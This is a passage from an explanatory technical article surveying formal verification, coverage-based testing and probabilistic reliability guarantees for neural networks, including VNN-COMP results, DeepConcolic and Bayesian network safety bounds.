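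The negative result for recurrent networks is much stronger. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, at each step. Suppose the network gives each string of letters a score. Bollig proves that no algorithm, however long it runs, can determine for every such network whether some string scores at least one half. The proof builds a recurrent network that imitates a probabilistic automaton, a machine that moves between states at random as it reads. The network's hidden state holds the probability that the automaton is in each of its states. Whether such an automaton accepts some string with probability at least one half was already known to be undecidable, so the question about networks is undecidable too.

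The question is undecidable because the strings can be any length. If they have at most 50 letters, a developer can write out the 50 updates as one long network without loops, and the question becomes decidable, though answering it may be slow.

### Oxford's use of slopes

Kwiatkowska's group bounded the output with a different method that needs almost no information about the network's internals. It relies on Lipschitz continuity, a fixed limit on how fast the output can change, which the group had already used to repair DLV.

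In the example, each input reaches y along two paths, through h1 and through h2, and the weights on each path have size 1. So y changes by at most 2 for each unit of change in an input. At the centre of the square y is 0, and each input varies by at most 0.1 from its value there. That gives a limit of 0 + 2 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4, which is too high to prove the property. Interval arithmetic gives the same figure, because both methods count the two paths as active at once, which can't happen. The verifier can lower the limit by evaluating more points. If it divides the square into quarters and runs the network at the centre of each, the largest output is 0.1 and each input varies by at most 0.05 within a quarter from its value at the centre. The limit is then 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, which proves the property.

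Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018) turned this idea into a verifier in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*. Their algorithm handles one input at a time and always evaluates next where the slope limit leaves the most room for an extreme value, closing in on the true minimum and maximum from both sides. Because it only has to run the network, it accepts sigmoid, tanh and other operations that Reluplex could not handle. Its running time grows with the number of inputs that may vary and hardly depends on how many units the network has. It therefore suits large networks with a few changing inputs but is very poorly suited to whole photographs, and the group's image experiments varied only small parts of each picture. A slope limit calculated from the weights is usually far too high, so the tool can estimate one from the points it has already evaluated, but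 the result is then guaranteed only if the estimate is not too low.

The game-based tool that succeeded DLV is designed to find the distance from an image to the nearest counterexample, a distance that Wu, Wicker and colleagues call the maximum safe radius. Suppose the example network raises an alarm when y exceeds 0.1, and the starting input is (0.5, 0.5). Changing x1 alone by just over 0.1 triggers the alarm, but so does changing both inputs by just over 0.05 in opposite directions. The radius, measured by the larger of the two changes, is therefore 0.05.

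The tool treats the search as a game in which one player picks a part of the image and the other changes the pixels in it. When the players cooperate to find the nearest counterexample, the outcome is the safe radius, within an error that depends on the slope limit and the grid. If the first player instead works against the second, the game measures how robust the separate parts of the image are. Every counterexample found gives an upper limit on the radius, and a systematic search gives a lower one, so a user can stop at any time and still have a valid range. Wu and colleagues tested the tool on digits, small photographs and traffic signs, where its upper limits were competitive with those of dedicated attack programs. The lower limits, which provide the proof, are harder to raise because the search has to rule out every smaller change.

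### From outputs back to inputs

All these methods start with a region of inputs and analyse the outputs it can produce. Learning only that a network is not robust on a region is not very informative, since the property might fail on almost all of the region or only in one corner. In *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2024) work backwards from a set of outputs to its preimage, which is the set of all inputs that lead to it.

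In the same example, the inputs that give y ≤ 0.1 form a diagonal band where x1 and x2 differ by at most 0.1. The band covers three quarters of the square. A linear upper bound on y can find part of such a set with little computation, because y is at most 0.1 wherever the bound is. Over the whole square, the bound is 0.2 at every point, so it identifies none of the band. After a split on which input is larger, the bound is exact in each branch. One branch gives the inputs with x1 ≥ x2 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0.1, the other gives the mirror image, and together they make up the whole band.

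On real networks, the algorithm splits inputs or ReLUs where it estimates the gain will be largest. At every stage it has a set of non-overlapping polytopes (flat-sided shapes) in which every input provably leads to the wanted output. Their total volume gives a guaranteed minimum for the share of the region where the property holds. The Oxford team applied it to aircraft collision avoidance, small control tasks and handwritten digits, which earlier preimage methods could not handle. For some images that an ordinary verifier could not prove robust, it certified part of the region.

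A share of volume equals a probability only if all inputs in the region are equally likely. The method also relies on the same linear bounds as other verifiers, so it has the same difficulty with large networks.

### How far proofs reach in 2026

The annual competition best shows the current scale. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), records eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. A year later there were eleven teams and 24 sets. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost, with at most one graphics processor. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

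In 2026, α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track instances, or 94%, with an average time limit of about 140 seconds. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, decided 3,108.

Nearly a third of the instances behind the headline figure come from a single set about classifying sentences, whose networks have only 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN solved all of those and 91% of the rest. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry that tries an attack and then linear bounds with no branching, decided 46%. It completed only 544 proofs, so branching accounts for much of the difference. The comparison is a little unfair to linear bounds, because the people who proposed three of the image sets had removed the instances that such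 bounds could easily prove.

When Reluplex first checked the ACAS Xu networks, each property took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances within a 116-second limit, many in about two seconds.

Network size is a poor guide to how much a tool has proved. The table lists some of the sets in order of network size, with α,β-CROWN's results.

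| Problem set | Parameters | What may vary | Average time limit | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 inputs, over the whole state space | 1.5 minutes | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 inputs, over part of the state space | 2 minutes | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | all 3,072 inputs, by 1/255 of full scale | 1.7 minutes | 123 of 200 |
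| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | all pixels, by a radius from 1 to 15 | 8 minutes | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| Indoor camera | 0.5 to 7.4 million | camera position by about 0.01 mm, or its angle by 0.00025° | 3.5 minutes | 99 of 100 |
| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 inputs, within small ranges | 17 minutes | 20 of 21 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | from 1 pixel to all 150,528 | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |

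The example network shows why a huge network can be easier to verify than a small one. If x1 lies between 0.5 and 0.6 and x2 between 0.4 and 0.5, then x1 − x2 is never negative, so both ReLUs are decided and y equals x1 − x2. In a small enough region, most of a network's ReLUs are likewise decided, and the rest of the proof is little more than multiplication. This helps explain how the indoor camera set can include networks with millions of parameters, since the camera moves by only a hundredth of a millimetre. The control certificates hold for every state of the system, but the networks have at most 4,000 parameters and six inputs. None of these sets combines a large network with a large region in many dimensions.

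The traffic-sign and transformer rows are sobering. No tool proved any traffic-sign property, though these networks are unusual in restricting most of their weights to +1 or −1. Nine years earlier, DLV had also found only counterexamples for its traffic signs. The transformers have only two or three layers, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 instances undecided. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the set contains hardly any false properties that would expose a faulty verifier, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other sets.

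Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that one layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs needs about 4 GB for its weights alone. They stored the weights in pieces on two processors and assembled each layer only when it was needed, which cut peak memory by more than a third on wide networks without changing the bounds. With branching, however, the adjustable slopes take up most of the memory, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin had not divided those up.

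Developers can also make a network easier to verify by rewarding provable robustness during training. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained this way, each tested on 10,000 pictures. The best of the six on CIFAR-10 labels 84% of the pictures correctly. For 66% of the pictures, α,β-CROWN also proved that the label stays the same when each pixel value shifts by up to two levels out of 255. For networks trained to withstand shifts of eight levels, accuracy falls to 57% and the proved share to 35%.

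With a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture, the verifier decided 95% of the 60,000 cases. It left 7% undecided for the standard CIFAR-10 network at two levels and 14% for a wider version of it. Such delays are acceptable when a developer is checking a fixed set of test pictures, but too long for checking live camera frames in a car.

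## Test coverage: adapting a rule from aircraft software

Developers can still test a network that is too large for a verifier, but they need a way to judge whether they have tested enough. Programmers of ordinary software use coverage for this. They list the parts of a program that tests should exercise, such as its lines or branches, and measure what share of them the tests reach.

### One condition at a time

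In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) start from a stricter rule called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which guidance for avionics software applies to the most critical programs. A decision is a true-or-false expression, and its conditions are the parts of it that are themselves true or false. For every condition, the tests must show that changing it alone can change the decision.

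Suppose a program acts only if "A and (B or C)" is true. Four tests satisfy the rule:

| Test | A | B | C | A and (B or C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | true |
| 2 | false | true | false | false |
| 3 | true | false | false | false |
| 4 | true | false | true | true |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and have different outcomes, so A affects the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. Three tests could not be enough. If one pair differed only in A and another only in B, the third pair would differ in both, leaving no pair for C.

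Tests 1 and 2 alone cover both branches. But if a programmer forgot C and wrote "A and B", the code would pass both tests, and only test 4 would reveal the mistake. Trying every combination would reveal more mistakes, but the number of combinations doubles with each condition. Ten conditions have 1,024 combinations, while MC/DC may need as few as 11 tests.

Some faults therefore go undetected. If the programmer wrote "exactly one of B and C" instead of "B or C", the code would still pass all four tests, and the tests would still achieve full MC/DC on it. The faulty code gives the wrong answer only when A, B and C are all true.

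### Counting neurons

Line and branch coverage are poor measures of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. The network's code is mostly loops that multiply and add, so processing almost any picture runs all of it, and what the network has learned is in the weights. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Kexin Pei and colleagues therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test.

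Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports that the standard 10,000 test pictures gave one small digit-reading network 100% coverage with a threshold of 0 and 24% with a threshold of 0.75. At low thresholds the target is too easy to be very useful. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs switched on nearly every neuron.

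### Neurons as conditions and decisions

Youcheng Sun and Daniel Kroening at Oxford, with Xiaowei Huang at Liverpool and three researchers at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, looked for more demanding criteria. A neuron's value depends on the neurons in the previous layer, much as a decision depends on its conditions. Their main criterion, sign-sign coverage, applies to a pair of neurons in neighbouring layers. Two inputs cover the pair if the earlier neuron switches on or off between them, no other neuron in its layer switches, and the later neuron also switches.

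Part of their own example network shows how this works:

```
h1 = ReLU(4·x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(−2·x2)
h3 = ReLU(−x1 + x2)
d  = ReLU(2·h1 − 7·h2 + h3)
```

In this example, h1 is the condition and d is the decision. For the input (3, −1), h1 is 11, h2 is 2 and h3 is off, so d is 22 − 14 = 8. For (0, −1), h1 is off, h2 is still 2 and h3 is off, so the sum inside d is −14 and d is off. Only h1 changed, and d changed with it, so these two inputs cover the pair in a way that fully meets the aim of MC/DC.

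Sun and colleagues give the inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, −1) for the same pair, but these fit the definition less well. From the first input to the second, h1 falls from 0.4 to 0 and h2 rises from 0 to 2. The definition counts a neuron at exactly 0 as on, so h2 has not switched. But the change in h2 lowers the sum inside d by 14, while the change in h1 lowers it by only 0.8. If only h1 had changed, the sum would have dropped to 0 and d would still have counted as on. Unlike a true-or-false condition that stays the same, which contributes nothing to a change in the decision, a neuron that stays on can contribute almost all of the change. Sign-sign coverage therefore does not establish that one neuron independently affects another, and establishing independent effect is the whole purpose of MC/DC.

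Three related criteria replace one or both of the switches with a large change in value. All four require more than neuron coverage because there are many more pairs than neurons. One network in the paper has hidden layers of 67, 22 and 63 neurons, for a total of 152 neurons and 2,860 pairs.

### Solving for the next test

Random pictures rarely cover a pair, because they usually switch many neurons at once. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, generate tests on purpose. "Concolic" combines "concrete", for running a program on actual inputs, with "symbolic", for reasoning about it through constraints. Their tool, DeepConcolic, alternates between the two:

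1. It runs the network on the tests it has and picks an unmet requirement together with the test that comes closest to meeting it. For sign-sign coverage, it looks for a condition neuron whose value is near the switching point.
2. It writes down which neurons should be on and which off. With that pattern fixed, the network is linear, so the requirements become linear inequalities. A solver finds the input that satisfies them with the smallest change to the original.
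3. It keeps the new input if it lies close enough to a picture whose correct label is known.
4. When the search is over, it compares the network's label for each new input with the label of the nearest known picture. If they differ, the input is a counterexample to robustness.

In the small network, suppose the tool starts from (0, −1) and must switch on h1 and d while keeping h2 on and h3 off. The relevant inequality is x1 ≥ −2·x2, and the nearest solution is roughly (0.67, −0.33). Here too, most of the change in d comes from h2, which drops from 2 to 0.67. Minimising the change to the input does nothing to limit changes in the other neurons' values.

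If the solver finds no solution, it may still be possible to cover the pair, because the solver has checked only one pattern for the earlier layers. Progress can also be slow. In an example run in *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021), the tool started with 100 pictures and reported sign-sign coverage of about 0.003% after ten new tests.

### Coverage reached and counterexamples found

Sun and colleagues trained ten networks to read handwritten digits, each with three to five hidden layers and at least 97% accuracy. Their tests covered 87% to 100% of the neuron pairs, and 6% to 19% of the test pairs were counterexamples. Each call to the solver took under a second on a laptop. For larger networks, they replaced the solver with a search that follows the network's derivatives. They tried 2,000 random pairs of neuron groups on VGG16, which DLV had also checked. Of the resulting tests,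 10% to 15% were counterexamples, including a traffic light that the network labelled "lipstick".

These results show that the method finds faults, but not that coverage is the reason. A solver that always looks for the smallest change to a picture might find as many with some other target. The DeepConcolic experiments give grounds for suspicion, because the share of tests that were counterexamples varied erratically:

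| Criterion | Digits, slight changes to any pixels | CIFAR-10, slight changes to any pixels | Digits, few pixels changed | CIFAR-10, few pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 13.93% | 0.79% | 0.53% | 5.59% |
| Sign-sign coverage | 0.02% | 0.36% | not run | not run |
| Boundary coverage (values outside the range seen in training) | 0.20% | 7.71% | 0.09% | 4.13% |

No criterion ranked first in every experiment. Sign-sign coverage is stricter than neuron coverage, but it produced a smaller share of counterexamples on both sets of pictures. However, the team tried it on only some of the neurons.

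### Whether coverage predicts faults

The case for coverage rests on an intuition, set out in a 2018 survey by Huang and colleagues, that a network is less likely to contain undetected bugs if tests have exercised more of its behaviour. Early experiments seemed to support this, since adding adversarial examples to a test set raised its coverage. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, pointed out that this also made the test set larger. They divided each neuron's usual range into sections and found that 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures reached 58.5% of all the sections. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised the figure to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 ordinary pictures instead raised it to 64.5%.

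They then compared test sets of equal size, with different proportions of adversarial examples, on nine combinations of network and data. For the measure just described, coverage had at least a moderate positive correlation with the proportion of adversarial examples in 3% of cases and a negative one in 45%. The best of the five neuron-based measures had a moderate correlation in 17%. They left sign-sign coverage out of this comparison because it takes so long to compute. Chen and colleagues argue that these measures cannot distinguish adversarial examples from ordinary pictures because both lie in much the same regions.

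Surprise coverage, a different kind of measure, did better. It is based on how far a network's internal values depart from those seen in training. One version had a moderate or stronger correlation on five of the nine combinations, but most of the correlations that the team rechecked became negative after a modest change to one setting.

Other studies reached similar conclusions. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports a weak negative correlation between neuron coverage and an estimate of robustness. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) concludes that coverage is a poor indicator of fault detection. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) reports that Harel-Canada and colleagues found fewer useful test inputs when their search took neuron coverage into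 account.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) confirmed in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* that searches guided by coverage find fewer defects than searches that follow derivatives. They also found that retraining a network with the derivative-based method does not repair the defects that the coverage-guided search found. The two searches may therefore find different faults, which is a reason to run both.

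Usman and colleagues, who include Youcheng Sun, accept that switching a neuron on once proves little, since almost every test exercises almost every neuron. They propose counting how many tests cover each item, and they defend the harder criteria. On the same pictures, the digit network with 100% neuron coverage had only 5.8% sign-sign coverage, measured over groups of neurons. The standard test set for TinyTaxiNet, which estimates an aircraft's position relative to the runway's centre line, reached 27.6%. They expect regulators to find these criteria easier to adopt because they resemble established ones. The resemblance may help with adoption, but it isn't evidence that the criteria work as well for networks as for code.

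In the newest large study, *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested language models from BERT to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They left out sign-sign coverage because it takes too much computation at that size. They compared harmless typing errors with ones that change the model's answer. For example, "Htow" for "How" made no difference, but "medicwne" for "medicine" reversed the model's answer about whether two questions meant the same thing. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only about 0.32% more than harmless ones did.

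Coverage was much better at measuring variety. It correctly ranked test sets by how varied their texts were in 44 of 56 comparisons, and by how well they represented the different classes in 30 of 33. It also helped somewhat in finding texts that fooled the model. Of 10,000 randomly altered texts, 1,589 did so. When the search kept building on texts that increased any of three coverage measures, the number rose to 2,045. With neuron coverage alone it was 1,604, barely more than with random alteration.

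### Evidence about the tests

A coverage figure is therefore evidence about the tests, mainly about how varied they are. Low figures are more useful than high ones. The 27.6% for TinyTaxiNet is a good reason to ask what its 7,386 test pictures leave out, even if some of the missing pairs turn out to be impossible to cover. A high figure rules out certain gaps in the tests, but on the evidence so far it is a poor guide to how many faults remain.

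Even 100% coverage would be far from a proof. The digit network with 2,860 pairs has 152 hidden neurons, which allow up to 2^152 combinations of on and off, or more than 10^45. Running one test in every combination that can occur could still miss errors. The network is linear within each combination, but one label's score can still overtake another's between the tested input and its neighbours.

Coverage also does not measure how often a network will fail in use. DeepConcolic chooses test images that switch particular neurons, so the share the network gets wrong depends on the solver and its settings. Estimating a failure rate requires random tests drawn from the conditions in which the network will operate.

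## Probabilistic guarantees: bounding how often a network fails

If a developer draws tests at random from the conditions of use, the number of failures supports a guarantee of the form "with confidence c, the probability of failure is at most p". This guarantee needs no information about the weights, so it works for a network of any size, but it never rules out failure completely.

### The zero-failure rule

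Suppose a network fails on a random input with probability p, and the tests are independent. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability

(1 − p)^n.

If a network fails each independent test with probability p, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. When p is one in a thousand, this probability first drops below 5% at n = 2,995, and it is even lower for larger p. So 2,995 tests without a failure support the claim that p is at most one in a thousand, at 95% confidence. For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the number of tests needed is about 3/p. A limit of one in a million takes about three million tests, and one in a billion takes about three billion.

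The tester must choose the number of tests in advance. Allowing one failure raises that number from 2,995 to about 4,740. If the developer retrains the network after a failure, the count restarts from zero.

"95% confidence" means that a network that fails too often has at most a 5% chance of passing the test, which is different from a 95% chance that a particular certified network is good. If a thousand developers each test a network that fails slightly more than once in a thousand inputs, about 50 will get a clean run by luck, and all 50 certificates will be false. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) measures this effect for certificates about data used to train controllers. False certificates stayed below the promised limit as a share of all attempts. But with 200 calibration examples, the false share of the certificates issued ranged from 7% on one task to nearly all on tasks where fewer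 than 5% of attempts earned a certificate.

### Why testing cannot establish one in a billion

In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA applied this kind of arithmetic to aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They had ordinary software in mind, but the argument doesn't depend on how the program was made. Their requirement was one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that only just met it would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the expected wait for a failure to 114 years, but these systems are so expensive that a tester can rarely run more than ten. At ten inputs a second, the requirement allows about 2.8 failures per million billion inputs, so the zero-failure rule would require roughly a million billion clean tests.

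Butler and Finelli considered several ways to save time, including extrapolating from the record of debugging. In an experiment they cite, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed its first bug and on 0.08% after they removed the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure.

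Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would imply. Engineers also can't confirm independence to the level they need by testing, because if two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably reveal no joint failures.

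Testing works for systems that receive inputs rarely in use but can process them quickly in a laboratory. For a program that handles one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected time to a failure falls from 1.14 million years in use to 16 months in the laboratory.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches the same conclusion with Bayesian reasoning. Someone who knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing should put the chance of it surviving another s hours at t/(t + s). An even chance of surviving a billion more hours therefore requires a billion hours without failure. By the same reasoning, even if a method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, the next one has a probability of success of only 11/12. Yet a requirement of at most one failure in a billion hours is not excessive,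 since at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a one-in-ten chance of a failure over 30 years.

Later writers often credited Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they deny having set one, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. They note that cheap computing makes longer tests possible, but say that the uncertainty then lies in the test equipment and in whatever judges the answers. For example, a computer processing a thousand pictures a second could test a neural network on three billion in five weeks, but the pictures would have to be independent samples of real driving, and someone would have to supply the correct label for each.

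For moderate claims, Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Where they can, merely following a standard may cause them to miss ways of reducing risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing while recognising that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate. Guidance for avionics software, by contrast, does not recommend any method of predicting reliability from development data.

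### Networks with uncertain weights

Kwiatkowska's group at Oxford used probability for a different purpose. Kwiatkowska explains that ordinary verifiers assume fixed weights and give deterministic guarantees, whereas a Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights. Training starts from a distribution chosen before seeing the data and shifts probability towards the weights that fit the examples best. Each draw from the resulting distribution, called the posterior, is an ordinary network with fixed weights. Where data are scarce, the networks drawn tend to disagree, which is a useful warning. Nobody can calculate the posterior of a realistic network exactly, so developers approximate it, often with a separate bell curve for each weight.

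Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, define probabilistic safety for a region T of inputs and a set S of safe outputs:

P_safe(T, S) = the probability, over weights w drawn from the posterior, that f_w(x) lies in S for every x in T.

Here f_w is the network with weights w. The inputs have no distribution. For any given draw of the weights, a single bad input in the region makes the network unsafe.

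The two-ReLU network used earlier to explain bounds can illustrate this. Its output, h1 + h2, never exceeds 0.2 when both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose the output is instead y = w(h1 + h2), where the uncertain weight w is drawn from a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.25, and safety requires y ≤ 0.3. The network is then safe throughout the region exactly when w is at most 1.5, which is two standard deviations above the mean, so its probabilistic safety is 97.7%.

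In a larger network nobody can read off the safe weights like this. Wicker and colleagues collect them in boxes, which gives a lower bound:

1. They draw a set of weights from the posterior and build a box around it by giving each weight a range.
2. They bound the output for every input in the region and every set of weights in the box at once, using intervals or linear bounds.
3. If all of those outputs are safe, they keep the box. Otherwise they discard it.
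4. After many draws, they merge overlapping boxes and add up the probabilities.

In the example, the box from 0.5 to 1.5 passes, because 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. It contains 95.4% of the probability. Adding the box from 0 to 0.5 raises the total to 97.7%. A box from 0.5 to 1.6 would fail and contribute nothing, even though most of the weights in it are safe. The bound may therefore be lower than the true probability, but it can't be higher.

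Large networks are difficult because, when the weights are independent, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities for each weight. If a network has 10,000 weights and the box covers 99.9% of the probability for each, the whole box contains less than 0.01% of the total probability.

Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, had estimated a similar probability by sampling. They repeatedly drew a network, ran an ordinary verifier on it, and recorded whether the property held. A standard formula requires 738 networks to get within five percentage points of the true probability at 95% confidence. Their method checks after each draw whether it can stop, and can finish after about 150 if all the networks give the same answer. The estimate has a small chance of being wrong, whereas the bound from boxes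 is certain, given the posterior.

### What the Oxford experiments found

Wicker and colleagues tested the boxes on a network with 512 hidden neurons that advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The network gave the right advice on 91% of test cases. They checked four properties, each over a stated set of encounters. "Fast" means at least 1,500 feet per minute.

| Property | Lower bound with intervals | Lower bound with linear bounds |
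|---|---|---|
| Always advises a fast descent | 0.9739 (136 seconds) | 0.9798 (723 seconds) |
| Always advises a fast climb | 0.9701 (117 seconds) | 0.9867 (628 seconds) |
| Never advises a fast descent | 0.9999 (26 seconds) | 0.9999 (139 seconds) |
| Never advises a fast climb | 0.9999 (26 seconds) | 0.9999 (148 seconds) |

The top left figure means that a network drawn from the posterior has at least a 97.39% chance of advising a fast descent at every point of the region. The remaining 2.61% is not the share of encounters that go wrong. A developer who draws one set of weights and freezes it would learn more by verifying that network directly.

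For a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, the bound was above 0.9 on more than half of 100 pictures of handwritten digits. But each pixel could change by only 0.001 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). That is about a quarter of one grey level, which is too small a change for an ordinary digital picture to record.

Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, added upper bounds, which can show that a network is probably unsafe. They divided all possible encounters in another collision-avoidance task into 1.8 million boxes, handled by 40 small Bayesian networks. They called a box safe if the correct advice held throughout it with probability above 0.98, and unsafe if that probability was below 0.05. About 74% of the boxes were safe, 20% unsafe and 6% in between. The calculation took 61 hours.

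The system's accuracy was 92%, so roughly 18% of its decisions were correct but not robust. Advice to turn sharply had the lowest rates, with 53% of boxes certified safe for one direction and 55% for the other. The team suspects that these cases had too few training examples. The label "unsafe" overstates the danger in some of these boxes, because a change from a gentle turn to a sharp one anywhere inside a box counts as a failure, even if it would not cause a collision.

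A Bayesian network normally averages the outputs of many draws, so the team also bounded this average. For one 50 km/h sign, they proved that the average probability given to the speed-limit class is at least 0.81 when every pixel shifts by up to two levels out of 255. For a meaningless sign, they proved that no class reaches 0.75, so the network remains unsure about every picture in the region. The network had 471,000 parameters but only two classes of sign. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio later obtained bounds up to 40% tighter by using the network's gradient to guide the search for safe weights (*Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, 2024).

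### Inputs, weights and added noise

A probability attached to a neural network may describe any of three random things.

| What is random | What the probability measures | What sets the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| The test inputs | how often one fixed network fails | the conditions of use |
| The weights | how likely a drawn network is to be safe throughout a region | the training data and the method of approximation |
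| Noise added on purpose | how often the network gives a label when someone disturbs its input | the developer |

A network that rarely fails on random inputs can still be easy to attack. In the two-ReLU network with its original fixed weights, the property "y is at most 0.19" fails only near two corners of the square. If all inputs in the square are equally likely, a random test fails about once in 400 tries, but an attacker can choose a corner every time. Cardelli and colleagues raise this objection to statistical methods that put a distribution on the inputs, because adversarial examples often occupy a tiny part of the input space. If there is no attacker, the failure rate may be the measure an engineer needs.

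In randomised smoothing, developers run the network on many noisy copies of a picture and take the majority label. If one label wins often enough, a theorem guarantees that the majority label stays the same for every picture within a certain distance of the original. For bell-curve noise with standard deviation 0.25 and a label that wins 99% of the time, that distance is about 0.58. The theorem guarantees local robustness for the majority vote rather than the original network. Developers also have to estimate the 99% from samples, so the result comes with a confidence level.

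### Probably approximately correct

Learning theory has a general form for guarantees about random inputs, called "probably approximately correct", or PAC:

P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ.

The error is the probability that the network gets a new input wrong. "Approximately" refers to the tolerated error ε, and "probably" refers to the small chance δ that the sample was misleading. The zero-failure rule is the simplest case, where ε is one in a thousand and δ is 5%.

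The theory also explains why developers hold back test data. Suppose training picks, out of M possible networks, one that makes no mistakes on n examples. Each network with an error rate above ε has a chance of at most (1 − ε)^n of making no mistakes on them, so the chance that any such network does is at most M(1 − ε)^n. With a million possible networks and ε at one in a thousand, keeping this chance below 5% takes about 16,800 examples. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, for which the same formula gives about 22 billion examples. With separate test data, M is 1, so 2,995 examples are enough.

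These guarantees require the examples to be drawn independently from the same distribution as the inputs the network will later receive, but nobody needs to know what that distribution is.

### Bensalem's two steps

In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng, Xiaowei Huang (who led the work on DLV) and three others conclude that existing work cannot achieve provable guarantees for such systems. They measure safety by the probability of failure on a random demand, as IEC 61508 does. For a network, this is the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong. Proofs of local robustness do not bound that total, and they are limited by the size of the network or the number of inputs that may vary.

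Bensalem and colleagues also doubt that an argument Littlewood and Strigini suggest for ordinary software applies to learned models. The argument treats careful development as evidence for a "probability of perfection", the chance that a program has no faults at all. Bensalem and colleagues think a learned model is unlikely to be perfect on a real task, because failures are too easy to find.

The conclusion is too strong if taken literally, because a verifier that determines whether a collision-avoidance network has a property proves something about that network. The conclusion is fair if "guarantee" means a limit on how often a whole system fails in the real world.

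Their alternative has two steps. Engineers analyse and test the system as a whole, partly in simulation, and then analyse its learned components separately. Logical formulas connect the two steps by stating what the system needs from a component, such as a limit on how often it misses a pedestrian. If the network's failures are unrelated to failures elsewhere, one overall error rate is enough. If they are correlated, the system needs an estimate for the current input. (Researchers at York use such error rates to choose a vehicle's actions.)

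Bensalem and colleagues don't expect the network to be safe enough alone, so they would run it beside a monitor. The monitor groups the network's past decisions into boxes according to the network's internal values, and marks each box as good or bad. It accepts new decisions that fall in good boxes and rejects those that fall in bad ones. Rejecting every decision would make the system perfectly safe but useless. Developers would estimate the error rate inside each box and the probability that a future input falls in any box.

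This needs a lot of data. By the zero-failure rule, limiting the error in one box to 1% takes 299 examples with no failures. Limiting it in a thousand boxes, with 95% confidence that every limit holds, takes 986 such examples per box, or nearly a million in total. The examples would have to be new, because the points used to construct a box cannot test it independently. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two estimates to future work, so their paper outlines a guarantee but does not yet derive one.

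### When conditions change

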